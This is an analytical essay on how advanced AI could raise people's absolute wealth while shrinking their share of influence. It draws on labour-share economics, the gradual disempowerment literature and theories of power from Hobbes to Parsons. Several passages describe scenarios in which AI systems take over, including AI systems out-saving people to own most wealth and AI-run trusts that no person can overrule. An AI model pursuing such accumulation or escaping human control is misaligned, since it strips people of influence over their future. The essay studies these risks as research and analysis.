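# Absolute and relative human power when AI raises what people can do but shrinks their share of influence

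## What does it mean to gain power and lose share at the same time?

There are two ways to measure people's power. Absolute power is what a person or group can do or obtain, and an increase in it over time is absolute empowerment. Relative power is their share of all the resources or influence in a system, which here includes AI systems and the people who own them. The distinction doesn't matter for most purposes, but absolute power can rise while relative power falls when the total grows very fast and most of the growth goes to others. A number of researchers expect advanced AI to bring growth of this kind. People could then live longer, know more and own more than any generation before them, and still have less and less influence over how the world runs.

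*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* forecasts both a gain in power and a loss of share once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Money will buy far more real-world results than it does now, while people without money will lose most of their ability to wield power, partly because states and companies will no longer have an incentive to care about them. The essay warns of a permanently static society, with today's imbalances of power amplified and then fixed in place. Its concern is not poverty, since governments could pay everyone an income out of the wealth AI creates.

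The word "power" has two common meanings. Power-to is the ability to bring something about. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes used this sense when he described power as a person's "present means" to some future good. Power-over is the ability to make others act as one wants. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined it as the extent to which one person can get another to do what she would not otherwise do. A farmer has more power-to with a tractor than with a hoe, but a landlord who can evict him has power over him whichever he uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), which collects these definitions, also records a long dispute over whether power-over is a kind of power-to or something different. An AI doctor, tutor or engineer plainly gives its user more power-to, but we cannot infer from that alone who has power over whom.

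### Share times total

Simple arithmetic connects the absolute measure with the relative one:

what people hold = their share × the total

People's holdings rise whenever total resources grow by a larger factor than the human share falls. Suppose people own everything at first, because AI systems hold nothing for ends of their own. If the world's resources then grow 1,000-fold while the resources people own grow 10-fold, the human share falls by a factor of 100, from 100% to 1%. With the same growth in the total, the share could fall to 0.1% before people owned less than they did at the start.

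This "1% world" is an illustration, not a forecast. "Resources" here means real purchasing power, so "ten times as much" means ten times as much food, energy, medical care and computing, not ten times as many dollars at higher prices.

If the example is spread over thirty years, people's holdings grow by about 8% a year, well above the growth of rich economies today, while the total grows by about 26% a year. The human share falls below half during the fifth year, when people are already some 40% richer, and after fifteen years it is 10%. The average person doesn't get poorer in any year, and anyone who looked only at their own bank balance would think the whole period had gone very well.

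Economics has a close parallel in Pascual Restrepo's (2025) model of an economy where computing can do all valuable work. In the model, the labour share, the part of total income that goes to wages, converges to zero, but wages stay above zero and settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. A person can live on a wage that is a vanishing fraction of GDP if GDP is large enough.

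The same arithmetic holds for extremely small shares. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), a blog essay that takes the optimistic side of this question, starts from estimates of 200 billion to a trillion galaxies in the observable universe. A billionth of that would still be hundreds of galaxies, enough by the essay's estimate for trillions of people to live in abundance. The essay treats it as highly uncertain whether people would get even a billionth, and in some of its scenarios they get nothing.

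People can gain power while losing share only if the total can grow. A parliament with 500 seats doesn't gain seats when the economy grows, so a party whose share falls from 100% to 1% goes from 500 seats to five. When the total is fixed, losing share also means losing power-to.

### Share relative to whom?

A share is relative to something, and writers who discuss "the human share" or "human disempowerment" use at least three different comparisons. These can give very different results, as in a small village of 1,000 people who each have one unit of resources. The total then grows to 1,000,000 units, and the ordinary villager ends up with ten.

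| Comparison | Who holds most of the rest | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people against AI systems | AI systems, for ends of their own | 100% | 1% |
| Most people (990 villagers) against the owners of AI (10 villagers) | The ten owners | 99% | 0.99% |
| One person against everyone else, AI systems included | AI systems or their owners | 0.1% | 0.001% |

In every row, the ordinary villager has ten times as much as before, and the villager's share falls by a factor of 100. But the situations are quite different.

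The comparison between all people and AI systems belongs to the literature on humanity losing control of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could end or permanently diminish human civilisation, includes the case where people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and rules, and the survey does not count this as a loss. The existential concern begins when they permanently lose that ability. On that view, a small share of resources is a warning sign that becomes a catastrophe if people also have no way to change course.

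If the divide is between most people and the owners of AI, the human share of wealth stays at 100%, because the ten owners are human, but the other 990 villagers go from holding nearly everything to holding under 1%. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* starts from this case and argues that even if AI reliably does what its operators want, it gives immense power to whoever controls it, because they need other people less and less. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, goes further and argues that the economic forces that supposedly push humanity aside instead concentrate wealth among some humans. Two people can therefore agree on every economic trend but disagree on whether "humans" are losing power, because only one of them counts the owners.

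The optimists' best argument comes from the remaining comparison, between one person and everyone else. There are about eight billion people, so an equal share of power would already be one part in eight billion. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* applies this to an ordinary life. A median worker who quits is replaced by somebody similar. The worker's purchases do not move prices, their vote almost never decides an election, and they have no say over which technologies appear or when. The essay concludes that such a person may not mind very much if AI systems replace the scientists, bankers and officials who shape their life, especially if the change brings cures and leisure. It assumes that people keep some income, from capital or redistribution.

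This seems accurate as a description of one person's influence, but it is less complete as an account of what that person stands to lose. A villager with 0.1% of the resources decides nothing alone, but she is one of 990 who together hold 99%, and anyone who wants the village's work done or its taxes paid has to keep those 990 reasonably content. She benefits from this even if she never exercises influence herself. Similarly, an employer can easily replace one worker but can't replace the whole workforce, at least until machines can do the work. The essay's author grants part of this, calling the loss "certainly very bad" from the viewpoint of a unified humanity, but doubts that many people live their lives from that viewpoint.

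The measured change in human power also depends on what is compared. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an absolute measure for AI systems to protect. It gives each person's power a number and combines the numbers so that extremely powerful people add almost nothing to the total. Adding one all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged. Some losses of power to one person also cannot be offset by any gain to another who was equally powerful. If power rises with holdings, this measure goes up in the village whether AI systems or ten owners take the rest, because 990 people have become ten times richer and the owners' fortunes add very little. The human share, however, is 1% if AI systems take the rest and 100% if the owners do. The survey *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead uses a scale of effective human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong human influence),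 and acknowledges that a score does not show how influence is divided among people.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., ICML 2025). The paper describes how people could lose influence gradually without any AI system seeking power, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of control. As machines become more competitive than people in one role after another, decision-makers who resist replacing people lose out to those who do not. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not function without human participation, a collective dependence that a single person does not notice.

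The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the ability to meet their needs or to affect outcomes at all. Both terms apply to each of the three systems the paper examines.

People steer the economy by what they buy and by doing work that firms depend on. If their disempowerment were only relative, they would live comfortably, perhaps far more comfortably than now, while their wages and purchases made up a shrinking share of what the economy responds to. Their disempowerment would become absolute once they could no longer pay for what they need.

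Culture is harder to measure. People might have more music, stories and companionship than ever while AI systems make and select nearly all of it, which would be a relative loss. The loss would be absolute if people could not influence their culture and it no longer did them any good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* singles out for praise the paper's point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and agrees that this constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete.

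Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour has little incentive to give those citizens representation. Their disempowerment is relative if the government still provides schools, pensions and safe streets, and absolute if they can neither get its protection nor change anything it does.

The two terms differ in whether people keep a certain level of welfare and influence, which doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that humanity would stay above that level. They foresee global and permanent disempowerment, which they think could plausibly end in extinction or something similar because human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms. That inference needs a further step in the 1% world. People there hold ten times what they held before, so they can still meet their old needs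 unless the cost of meeting them rises more than tenfold, their share keeps falling after growth has slowed, or somebody takes what they have. Each of these could happen, but the 1% figure alone doesn't imply any of them.

The closest published scenario to the 1% world is in the philosopher Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People keep the power-to that Bales cares about most, the capacity to build a good life with food and shelter, friendships and something worthwhile to do. Bales calls them disenfranchised because they have no say in the broadest course of civilisation. But he leaves it somewhat open whether they are disempowered, because the word seems to fit better the worse one thinks the outcome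 is, and some readers will see nothing wrong with a thriving Earth in a galaxy that belongs to AI systems.

In the smaller example, it is also unclear whether a person in the 1% world is more or less powerful than before. They have ten times the resources they once had, but humanity's share of all resources has fallen from 100% to 1%.

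## Why would the human share shrink while people grow richer?

At least three shares could fall as AI spreads. Wages could become a smaller share of total income. The typical person could own a smaller share of the wealth that people hold. And people as a whole could own a smaller share of all wealth, because AI systems would hold or direct the rest for their own ends.

Wages' share of income, the typical person's share of wealth, and humanity's total share can each fall without the others falling. If everyone in a village of 1,000 people owned one robot and lived on the income from it, hardly anyone would earn a wage, but the typical villager's share of the village's wealth would stay the same. If ten villagers owned all the robots, the typical villager's share would fall, but humanity's total share would not. Economists have studied wages most closely. They have written much less about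 AI systems as owners, the case in which humanity as a whole loses share.

### Wages as a part of total income

Income goes either to workers as wages (the labour share) or to the owners of machines, buildings, land and other assets (the capital share). In rich countries the capital share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The usual explanation for why it didn't keep rising as machines multiplied enormously is that machines need people to run them. When a workshop has more hammers than workers to swing them, another hammer adds little, so the price of hammers falls and the workers' pay rises.

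Economists call capital and labour gross complements if an increase in capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. Which of these holds depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch to whichever input has become relatively cheaper. Below 1, capital and labour are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. Take an economy that pays 60% of its income as wages, and let capital per worker grow 100-fold while nothing else changes. The textbook formula with a constant elasticity gives these results:

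| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.7 times as high | 99% | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 (the dividing line) | 6.3 times as high | 60% | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 (substitutes) | 21 times as high | 13% | 4.6 times as high |

Workers who keep 99% of the income earn lower wages than workers who keep 13%, because total income is so much smaller in the first case. A falling labour share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that workers are getting poorer.

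Trammell and Patel's essay responds to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality grows without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. His argument requires capital and labour to be substitutes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. But they think he will be right once robots and computers can do all the work. An extra robot will then add to output without an extra worker, and the share of income going to the robots' owners will rise towards 100%.

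We can't tell from the old estimates whether this will happen, because they come from economies in which every supply chain contained people. Trammell made this point in June 2026, when Patel interviewed him and the economist Alex Imas. Even if a factory looks fully automated, people built its machines or the machines that made them. When labour is counted along the whole supply chain, capital earns only about half the value of American computers and electronics.

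### How wages can hold up while their share vanishes

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo works out what happens to wages in such an economy. He assumes that in every kind of work, some finite amount of computing can replace a person, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size without slowing the rest of the economy.

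Machines eventually do bottleneck work of every kind, even if some people still work alongside them. Otherwise a fixed number of people would hold up the growth of everything else, and it would pay to put computers on the job. Some supplementary work may stay with people, but if their pay rose above the cost of the computing that could replace them, computers would take that too. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes a plain sum:

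output = A × (computing + the computing it would take to replace all workers)

Here A is the value that one unit of computing produces, and a worker earns A times the number of units needed to replace them. If a unit produces $5,000 a year and replacing a worker takes ten units, the worker earns $50,000 a year. In a country with a million such workers, labour's share of all income falls from half to about 1% as computing grows from ten million units to a billion, while each worker still earns $50,000.

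Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, and that computers could eventually reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would together perform at most about 10^28. That is far more than today's computers, but if computers reached 10^54, the labour share could be no more than about one part in 10^26.

Wages can also grow in the model. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research, better technology multiplies the value of everything, including human work. If computing grows 10% a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (a value of 2 for the relevant term in his equations), technology improves by 5% a year. Production workers' wages also grow 5% a year, but output grows 15%, so their share of output falls toward zero even as they get richer.

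Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so if a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, they must produce at least as much there. This guarantee applies to workers as a group, and wages in a single profession can still fall. If software limits automation while computing power is plentiful, a profession's wages drop abruptly when a program can do the last of its tasks.

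The guarantee also fails if the zone without AI needs land or energy that AI systems would pay more for. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, expects innovation to keep wages up for years, perhaps long after AI can do every job, but not forever. He expects technology to approach physical limits while a growing number of AI workers pushes up the price of land and energy. A person might then be unable to earn enough to buy the food that the land could have grown. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Restrepo, writing later the same year, expects AI to expand the supply of energy and usable land as well. He argues that if it doesn't, landowners will gain more than workers lose, but workers who own no land would still be worse off. Restrepo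 and Barnett disagree about whether wages will rise, but the labour share collapses in both accounts.

### Services that people want from people

Some economists don't accept that the labour share will collapse. Customers may want a human teacher, nurse or musician even when a machine performs just as well, and the supply of humans will be limited. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and expects spending to move towards it.

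Imas starts from the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2% do now. Food got cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. One study he relies on attributes over three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes manufactured goods nearly free, he expects most people to start spending as the rich do now.

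Imas also has experimental evidence that people value a human maker. He and a colleague had people bid for art prints. Telling bidders that a print was one of a kind raised the value of human-made prints by 44% but AI-made prints by only 21%, apparently because people assume that anything a machine makes could be made again. The experiment shows a real preference at today's incomes and with today's alternatives, but not what share of their budget people would spend on human work if they were a thousand times richer.

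Trammell takes the argument seriously enough to build a model in which it succeeds. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines people whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

These people care far more about machine-made goods, which can give them up to 10 units of satisfaction, than about human services, which can give them at most 1. But the supply of human services is fixed at, say, one unit per person, while the supply of machine-made goods keeps growing. With one unit of machine-made goods each, people spend 9% of their money on human services. With five units they spend about half, and with ten units almost 99%. By then they have so many goods that another one adds almost nothing to their satisfaction, while a human service such as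 a concert still adds as much as before.

Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will fall towards zero, mainly because the list of machine-made goods won't stay fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would tire of extra horses, cheese and yurts and end up spending all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and telephones that no number of horses could replace. Only Coca-Cola may make its original drink, but that drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing new drinks. AI would speed up invention, and most of what it invents would need no human labour.

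Human services also take up the customer's time. People who spend an evening at a play can't spend it on other entertainment, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, they might turn down the play even if it were free.

Imas answers that the right comparison is with teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers, not singers. The categories he lists employ nearly 50 million Americans. He says the labour share may well fall but will remain a substantial part of the economy, which is a narrower claim than his critics sometimes attribute to him. In a comment on the essay, Trammell objects that Imas's model leaves out new kinds of goods. Both cite a study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budget on labour-intensive goods, but that the labour share still fell as the country got richer.

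Trammell seems to have the better argument about the very long run, and Imas about the next few decades, when many people will have more money and will still want a human to look after their children. Neither can quantify their argument. Much of a doctor's work doesn't depend on patients wanting a human, and Imas complains in Patel's interview that nobody has collected data on what customers would pay to keep a person in each part of a job.

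### How narrow is the path to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that the labour share could fall a long way but doubts that it would reach zero. He finds that this could happen only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task or if capital keeps growing for ever. He reports that the AI policy researcher Séb Krier reached much the same conclusion, that the share would reach zero only under very exact conditions.

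Albrecht's main reason is depreciation. People save and invest only if the return covers their machines' loss in value and pays them for waiting. Fast progress makes machines more useful but also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% on top, each new machine has to earn 33% a year. If the return drops below that at any level of wealth, however large, capital stops growing. The capital share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

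Restrepo doesn't answer this objection, because he assumes that computing keeps growing. But his model suggests that Albrecht's two paths are one. In the model, computers can replace workers in every task at a fixed rate, and workers still earn a wage. Their share goes to zero only because computing keeps growing.

*Growth Automation and the Long Run Share* (2021) derives a zero labour share from more basic conditions. Robots must be able to make more robots, some households must be patient enough to keep saving, and very rich people must divide their spending among goods in roughly fixed proportions. Imas rejects the last condition because he expects people to shift their spending towards human services as they get richer. Albrecht doubts whether robots would stay profitable enough for the saving to continue.

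The economist Garett Jones has sketched how the capital share could go to zero instead. If AI makes capital as plentiful as air, capital may cost as little as air and earn its owners nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents this as a thought experiment and a *reductio*, not a prediction, but it correctly implies that owners earn a large share only if what they own stays scarce relative to the uses people and machines find for it.

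A stable labour share below 5% would have much the same consequences for who influences the future as a share of zero, as Trammell himself says. A larger share would too, if almost all of it went to a few star entertainers. Even if capital's share rose only to Albrecht's 70% or 80%, the labour share would fall to a half or a third of its current level.

### The typical person's part of human wealth

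As wages shrink relative to other income, people's incomes depend more on what they own, and people own very unequal amounts. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If wages disappeared and every kind of property earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

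The actual jump would probably be larger, because poorer families hold less of their wealth in assets that AI is likely to make more valuable. The poorer half of Americans hold roughly half of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots or run data centres. Company shares are much more likely to gain value. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1%, which puts the Gini coefficient for shares at 0.9 or higher.

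Trammell and Patel then ask whether inequality would stop rising. It would settle at some very high level, perhaps 0.95, if everybody paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and had no sudden losses. But the rich tend to save a larger fraction, and when nearly all income comes from investments, that difference compounds. If one family's wealth grows two percentage points faster a year than another's, the ratio of their wealth doubles about every 35 years. In the past, extra saving by the rich pushed returns down and wages up, which limited the rise in inequality, but full automation would remove that limit.

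The rich also tend to earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, partly because they could afford better managers and had access to more investments. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private and closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell was less worried about this by June 2026. He told Patel that small investors can already invest in most of the economy, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before long, and that he expected access to keep improving. Equal access would remove the difference in returns but not the difference in saving.

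Fortunes have shrunk in the past partly because heirs squandered them and newcomers with good ideas overtook them. Neither check looks secure. Trammell and Patel expect more families to put their money in trusts that spend slowly. And if AI does the inventing and managing, a newcomer with good ideas but no capital has nothing special to offer. They conclude that, without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started rich, saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

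Today's rich might not be the winners, though. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the blogger Beren Millidge (Beren, 2024) compares AI with the industrial revolution, when factory owners started with much less than landowners but soon overtook them because factories earned higher returns and could multiply faster. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital with similarly high returns, including computing power and the AI systems themselves. Someone who holds a broad mix of today's assets could keep all their wealth and still fall far behind the owners of this new capital.

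People who foresee this have a reason to start competing early. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households who know that their wealth will decide how much AI labour they control. Each saves more to get a larger share of that labour, but the contest is zero-sum. If all households increase their savings in the same proportion, total capital grows but each household's share stays the same.

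### People's part of all wealth

The owners discussed so far have all been people, so the human share of wealth has not fallen. Some critics of Trammell and Patel think this focus on human owners misses the larger danger. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, suggests that once AI systems multiply without limit and can do everything people do, the distribution of wealth among humans may be the wrong question. A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper argued in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that AI systems, which will understand the new economy better than people do, are likely to end up owning the capital themselves.

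AI systems could come to own most wealth without stealing anything. In the June 2026 interview, Patel compared the process to natural selection. If some owners reinvest everything they earn while others spend part of it, the reinvestors' wealth grows faster. After long enough they own most of the wealth, and what they want largely determines what the economy produces. Trammell agreed with the logic. A person who has had enough of what capital can buy spends more and saves less, but a person or AI system that never has enough would keep saving.

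A small calculation shows how this could look. Suppose that all wealth earns 10% a year, compounded continuously. People spend three percentage points of that and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows at 7%. AI systems own 1% of all wealth at the start, spend nothing, and grow at the full 10%. After t years,

human share = 99e^(0.07t) / (99e^(0.07t) + e^(0.10t))

| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
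|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | about 1,100 times | 83% |
| 200 | about 1.2 million times | 20% |
| 300 | about 1.3 billion times | 1.2% |

People lose their majority after about 153 years, when their wealth and annual spending are both some 45,000 times what they were at the start. After 300 years they are nearly in the 1% world, although nobody took anything from them and their wealth grew every year.

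The human share depends on the three-point gap in growth rates, not on the 10% return. If all wealth earned 3%, the shares in the table would be the same, but people would be no richer after 300 years than at the start. If it earned 2%, their wealth would shrink by 1% a year. The same difference in saving can reduce only people's share of wealth or their wealth as well, depending on how fast the economy grows. The AI systems' starting stake has little effect. If they began with 0.1% instead of 1%, people would keep their majority for only another 77 years. A wider gap matters much more. If AI systems' wealth grew ten points faster than people's, people would lose their majority in 46 years.

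The example depends most on the assumption that AI systems can own wealth. An AI system that manages a pension fund without owning it makes the pensioners richer, however little it spends on itself. Software generally can't own property under current law, so the example would require a change in the law or an arrangement with the same effect, such as a company or trust that AI systems run for their own purposes and that no person can overrule. Without either, the selection argument still applies, but the winners are thrifty people rather than AI systems.

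The example also assumes that AI systems keep wanting to accumulate wealth for centuries, that the 10% return is what remains after paying for their electricity and repairs, and that nobody taxes, seizes or gives away any of it. A 10% return can't last forever. Total wealth would grow about six-million-fold in the first 200 years, and eventually there wouldn't be enough energy or materials to sustain that growth.

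An obvious historical objection is that people who love accumulating wealth have always existed and don't own the world. In Patel's interview, Trammell explains that their fortunes shrank after they died because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel adds that before index funds it was hard to own a slice of the whole economy, so many old fortunes missed the industries that grew. Imas thinks the reason is partly psychological, since rich people mostly want admiration and eventually buy it by building libraries. But he accepts that the argument works for anyone who wants to accumulate wealth for its own sake. AI systems needn't die or leave their money to heirs who squander it, and whether they would spend it to win admiration depends on how people train them.

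The result also depends heavily on the example's assumption that people always spend 3% of their wealth, which makes their spending grow 7% a year. If they began at the same level of spending but let it grow by only 6% a year, they would still be spending 400 times as much after a century, and their share of all wealth would never fall below 96%. Humanity could therefore keep a large share by letting its spending grow slightly more slowly. But one person's restraint has almost no effect on the human share, so each person has little reason to spend less to protect it.

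## Is one side's power always another side's loss?

People in the 1% world have gained a great deal of power if power is the ability to do things, but they have lost nearly all of it if power is always relative, so that one side can gain only what another loses.

Game theorists call a contest zero-sum if every gain to one side is an equal loss to the others, and variable-sum if everyone can gain or lose together. Political theorists have long disagreed about which describes power. Thomas Hobbes wrote two accounts of power, one fitting each view.

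### Hobbes's two accounts

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes starts from a person's faculties, such as strength and knowledge, and adds the riches, authority and friends that people acquire by using them. Because one person's power hinders the effects of another's, he concludes that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and that equal powers destroy each other. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (Field, 2014) illustrates this with two people racing to grab an apple. The slower runner may be very fast, but she still doesn't get the apple.

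Hobbes defines power in *Leviathan* (1651) as a person's "present means" to some future good, without mentioning a rival. He counts friends as power because they are "strengths united", and two people who become friends each gain the other's help without anyone else having to lose any. Hobbes thinks the greatest human power is that of a state, in which many people combine their powers by consent.

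Only the account in the *Elements* is zero-sum, because it measures power as excess. If one farmer can harvest 10 tonnes of grain and her neighbour can harvest 6, her power is +4 and his is −4, and the excesses would add up to zero for any two harvests. If a better plough adds 5 tonnes to each harvest, the excesses don't change, so neither farmer gains power by this measure, although both gain if power is measured as present means. In the 1% world, people start with one unit of resources and AI systems with none, and people end with 10 units and AI systems with 990. People's means grow tenfold, but their excess over AI systems falls from +1 to −980.

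Field argues that even in the *Elements*, Hobbes mostly uses "power" for the faculties themselves. Hobbes defines glory as the feeling that one's own power exceeds a rival's, which would be an odd definition if "power" already meant the excess. He also describes evenly matched people as equal in power, not as having none. On this reading, power is the faculty itself, and the comparison only determines who wins when two people's powers conflict, so a runner who loses the apple to someone faster can still run for a doctor.

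Power in *Leviathan* still depends heavily on other people, but it need not be zero-sum. Field argues that Hobbes came to see all of a person's power as depending on others' help, or at least on their not interfering. Hobbes calls the sciences a "small power" because few people recognise them. He also says that a person's worth is whatever others would give for the use of his power, so a good general is worth much less in peace than in war, even if his skills haven't changed. A judge may gain worth when peace comes, but his gain need not equal the general's loss.

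Hobbes is nevertheless famous for describing life without government as a war of everyone against everyone, in which one person's power threatens everyone else's. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, attributes this to the circumstances Hobbes describes, where goods are scarce and there is little trust or enforceable law, rather than to his definition of power. Hobbes himself says people fight because they want something they can't both have, because each fears that the other will strike first, or because they want others to think them superior. All three causes can be stronger or weaker, so how far one person's power comes at another's expense can vary too.

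### The case for zero-sum power

The belief that power is zero-sum is much older than Hobbes. Read cites the historian Benedict Anderson, who found in old Javanese culture the idea that the universe contains a fixed amount of power, so concentrating it in one place requires reducing it elsewhere. The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, believed the same about power and wealth, and thought nations enriched themselves by impoverishing their neighbours.

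Modern realists in international relations, who emphasise that no higher authority keeps states safe, generally accept that trade can make both sides richer. But many still treat power as zero-sum. Robert Gilpin wrote in 1975 that "one state's gain in power is by necessity another's loss". Even when two states were both getting richer, he thought the political question was how their gains changed their relative positions. John Mearsheimer argued in 2001 that every state's overriding goal is to maximise its share of world power, and a share can rise only if somebody else's falls.

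Gilpin's view would imply that people in the 1% world have lost power however rich they are. Read points out that the realist argument also depends on assuming that a state's power today is its chance of winning a future war. If one side has a 60% chance of winning, the other has 40%, so power in this sense is zero-sum. Read thinks we should not be quick to dismiss or accept this assumption, because the possibility of violence never quite disappears from politics.

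In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin (1979) rejects the assumption that one side's power is always another side's loss. He argues that we can't say how powerful a state is without saying whom it is trying to influence and what it wants them to do. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but threatening voters with them would guarantee defeat in a mayoral election in New Haven. He compares a state with the wrong resources to a card player who has a great bridge hand but is playing poker.

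Baldwin also points out that power-over, as Robert Dahl defined it, isn't zero-sum. Two countries can gain power over each other at the same time. When they begin to trade, for example, each gets something it can threaten to withhold.

William Riker applied the zero-sum view to democracies in 1962, but for a different reason. He accepted that political rivals share some interests, but proposed ignoring those interests because this made it easier to study how to win. This simplifying assumption can't be evidence that power is zero-sum. Read objects that it also leaves out how democratic competition survives. A party that loses an election will accept the result only if the rules protect its ability to compete again. Rivals have to create and sometimes defend those rules together, which Read also counts as an exercise of power.

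Some writers have defined power in ways that make it zero-sum, or close to it. In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes defined power as affecting people in ways that go against their interests. Under this definition, Read notes, an oppressed group could free itself only by harming others, possibly including its own allies. In 2005 Lukes revised the definition so that power could affect other people's interests for better or worse, and used "domination" for the harmful kind.

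### Power that people create together

The sociologist Talcott Parsons developed the most complete variable-sum theory in the 1950s and 1960s. He was responding to C. Wright Mills, who had argued that a small elite was gathering a growing share of power in America. Parsons objected that Mills looked only at how a society divides power and ignored how it produces power.

Parsons modeled the creation of power on banking. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends the money to firms, and the firms' investments can make everyone richer. Similarly, citizens commit to obeying a government's laws and supporting its policies, and the government uses these commitments to achieve things they all want. His example was the New Deal, which expanded the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s.

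Power can also shrink for everyone. A bank fails if too many depositors want their money back at once, and Parsons thought trust in government had been damaged in much the same way in the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies accused people of disloyalty. He treated zero-sum power as a special case that occurs when a political system merely follows its routines. He compared this to an economy with no net new investment, where one person can get richer only at another's expense.

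Read thinks this is the best variable-sum theory available but finds a serious gap in it, because Parsons explains how a whole society's power can grow but not who ends up with it. Read compares him to an economist who can measure GDP but says nothing about the median household's income. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to explain how the first states arose around 3000 BC. Those states created an enormous amount of new power, but Mann thought that ordinary people probably lost by it, because they could no longer walk away from their rulers.

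If AI systems make civilisation a thousand times more capable, total power in Parsons's sense will have grown, but most people could have less of it than before.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt also thought that people create power together, but for her it exists when they act together in public and disappears when they disperse. Read values this account because it gives individual citizens a role, while in Parsons's theory they mostly hand power to the government and then obey it. But he finds it too narrow. Arendt described power and violence as opposites, yet her examples of power included the Vietnamese guerrillas, who defeated the American army partly through very effective violence. She also treats power more as something present or absent than as a quantity, which makes it hard to ask whether the total has risen or fallen.

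Read finds a more promising start in an article about elections by the political theorist Mark Haugaard. The losers of a violent struggle may remain subordinate for good, but in a working democracy they keep the ability to win next time. Haugaard therefore argues that democratic rules increase the total amount of power rather than just dividing it. This argument works only if the losers have a real chance of winning later. A group that is certain to lose every future contest gains much less from the rules, even if it keeps the right to vote.

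Read doesn't offer a finished theory of his own, but he sets out what a better one would have to do:

- explain how conflict and cooperation mix in the same relationship
- cover slavery, oligarchy and war as well as relations between equals
- help people criticise existing regimes, not only defend them
- trace a gain for the whole society down to individuals, households and classes
- explain whether democratic rules expand power or only redistribute it, and what permanent winners and losers do to them

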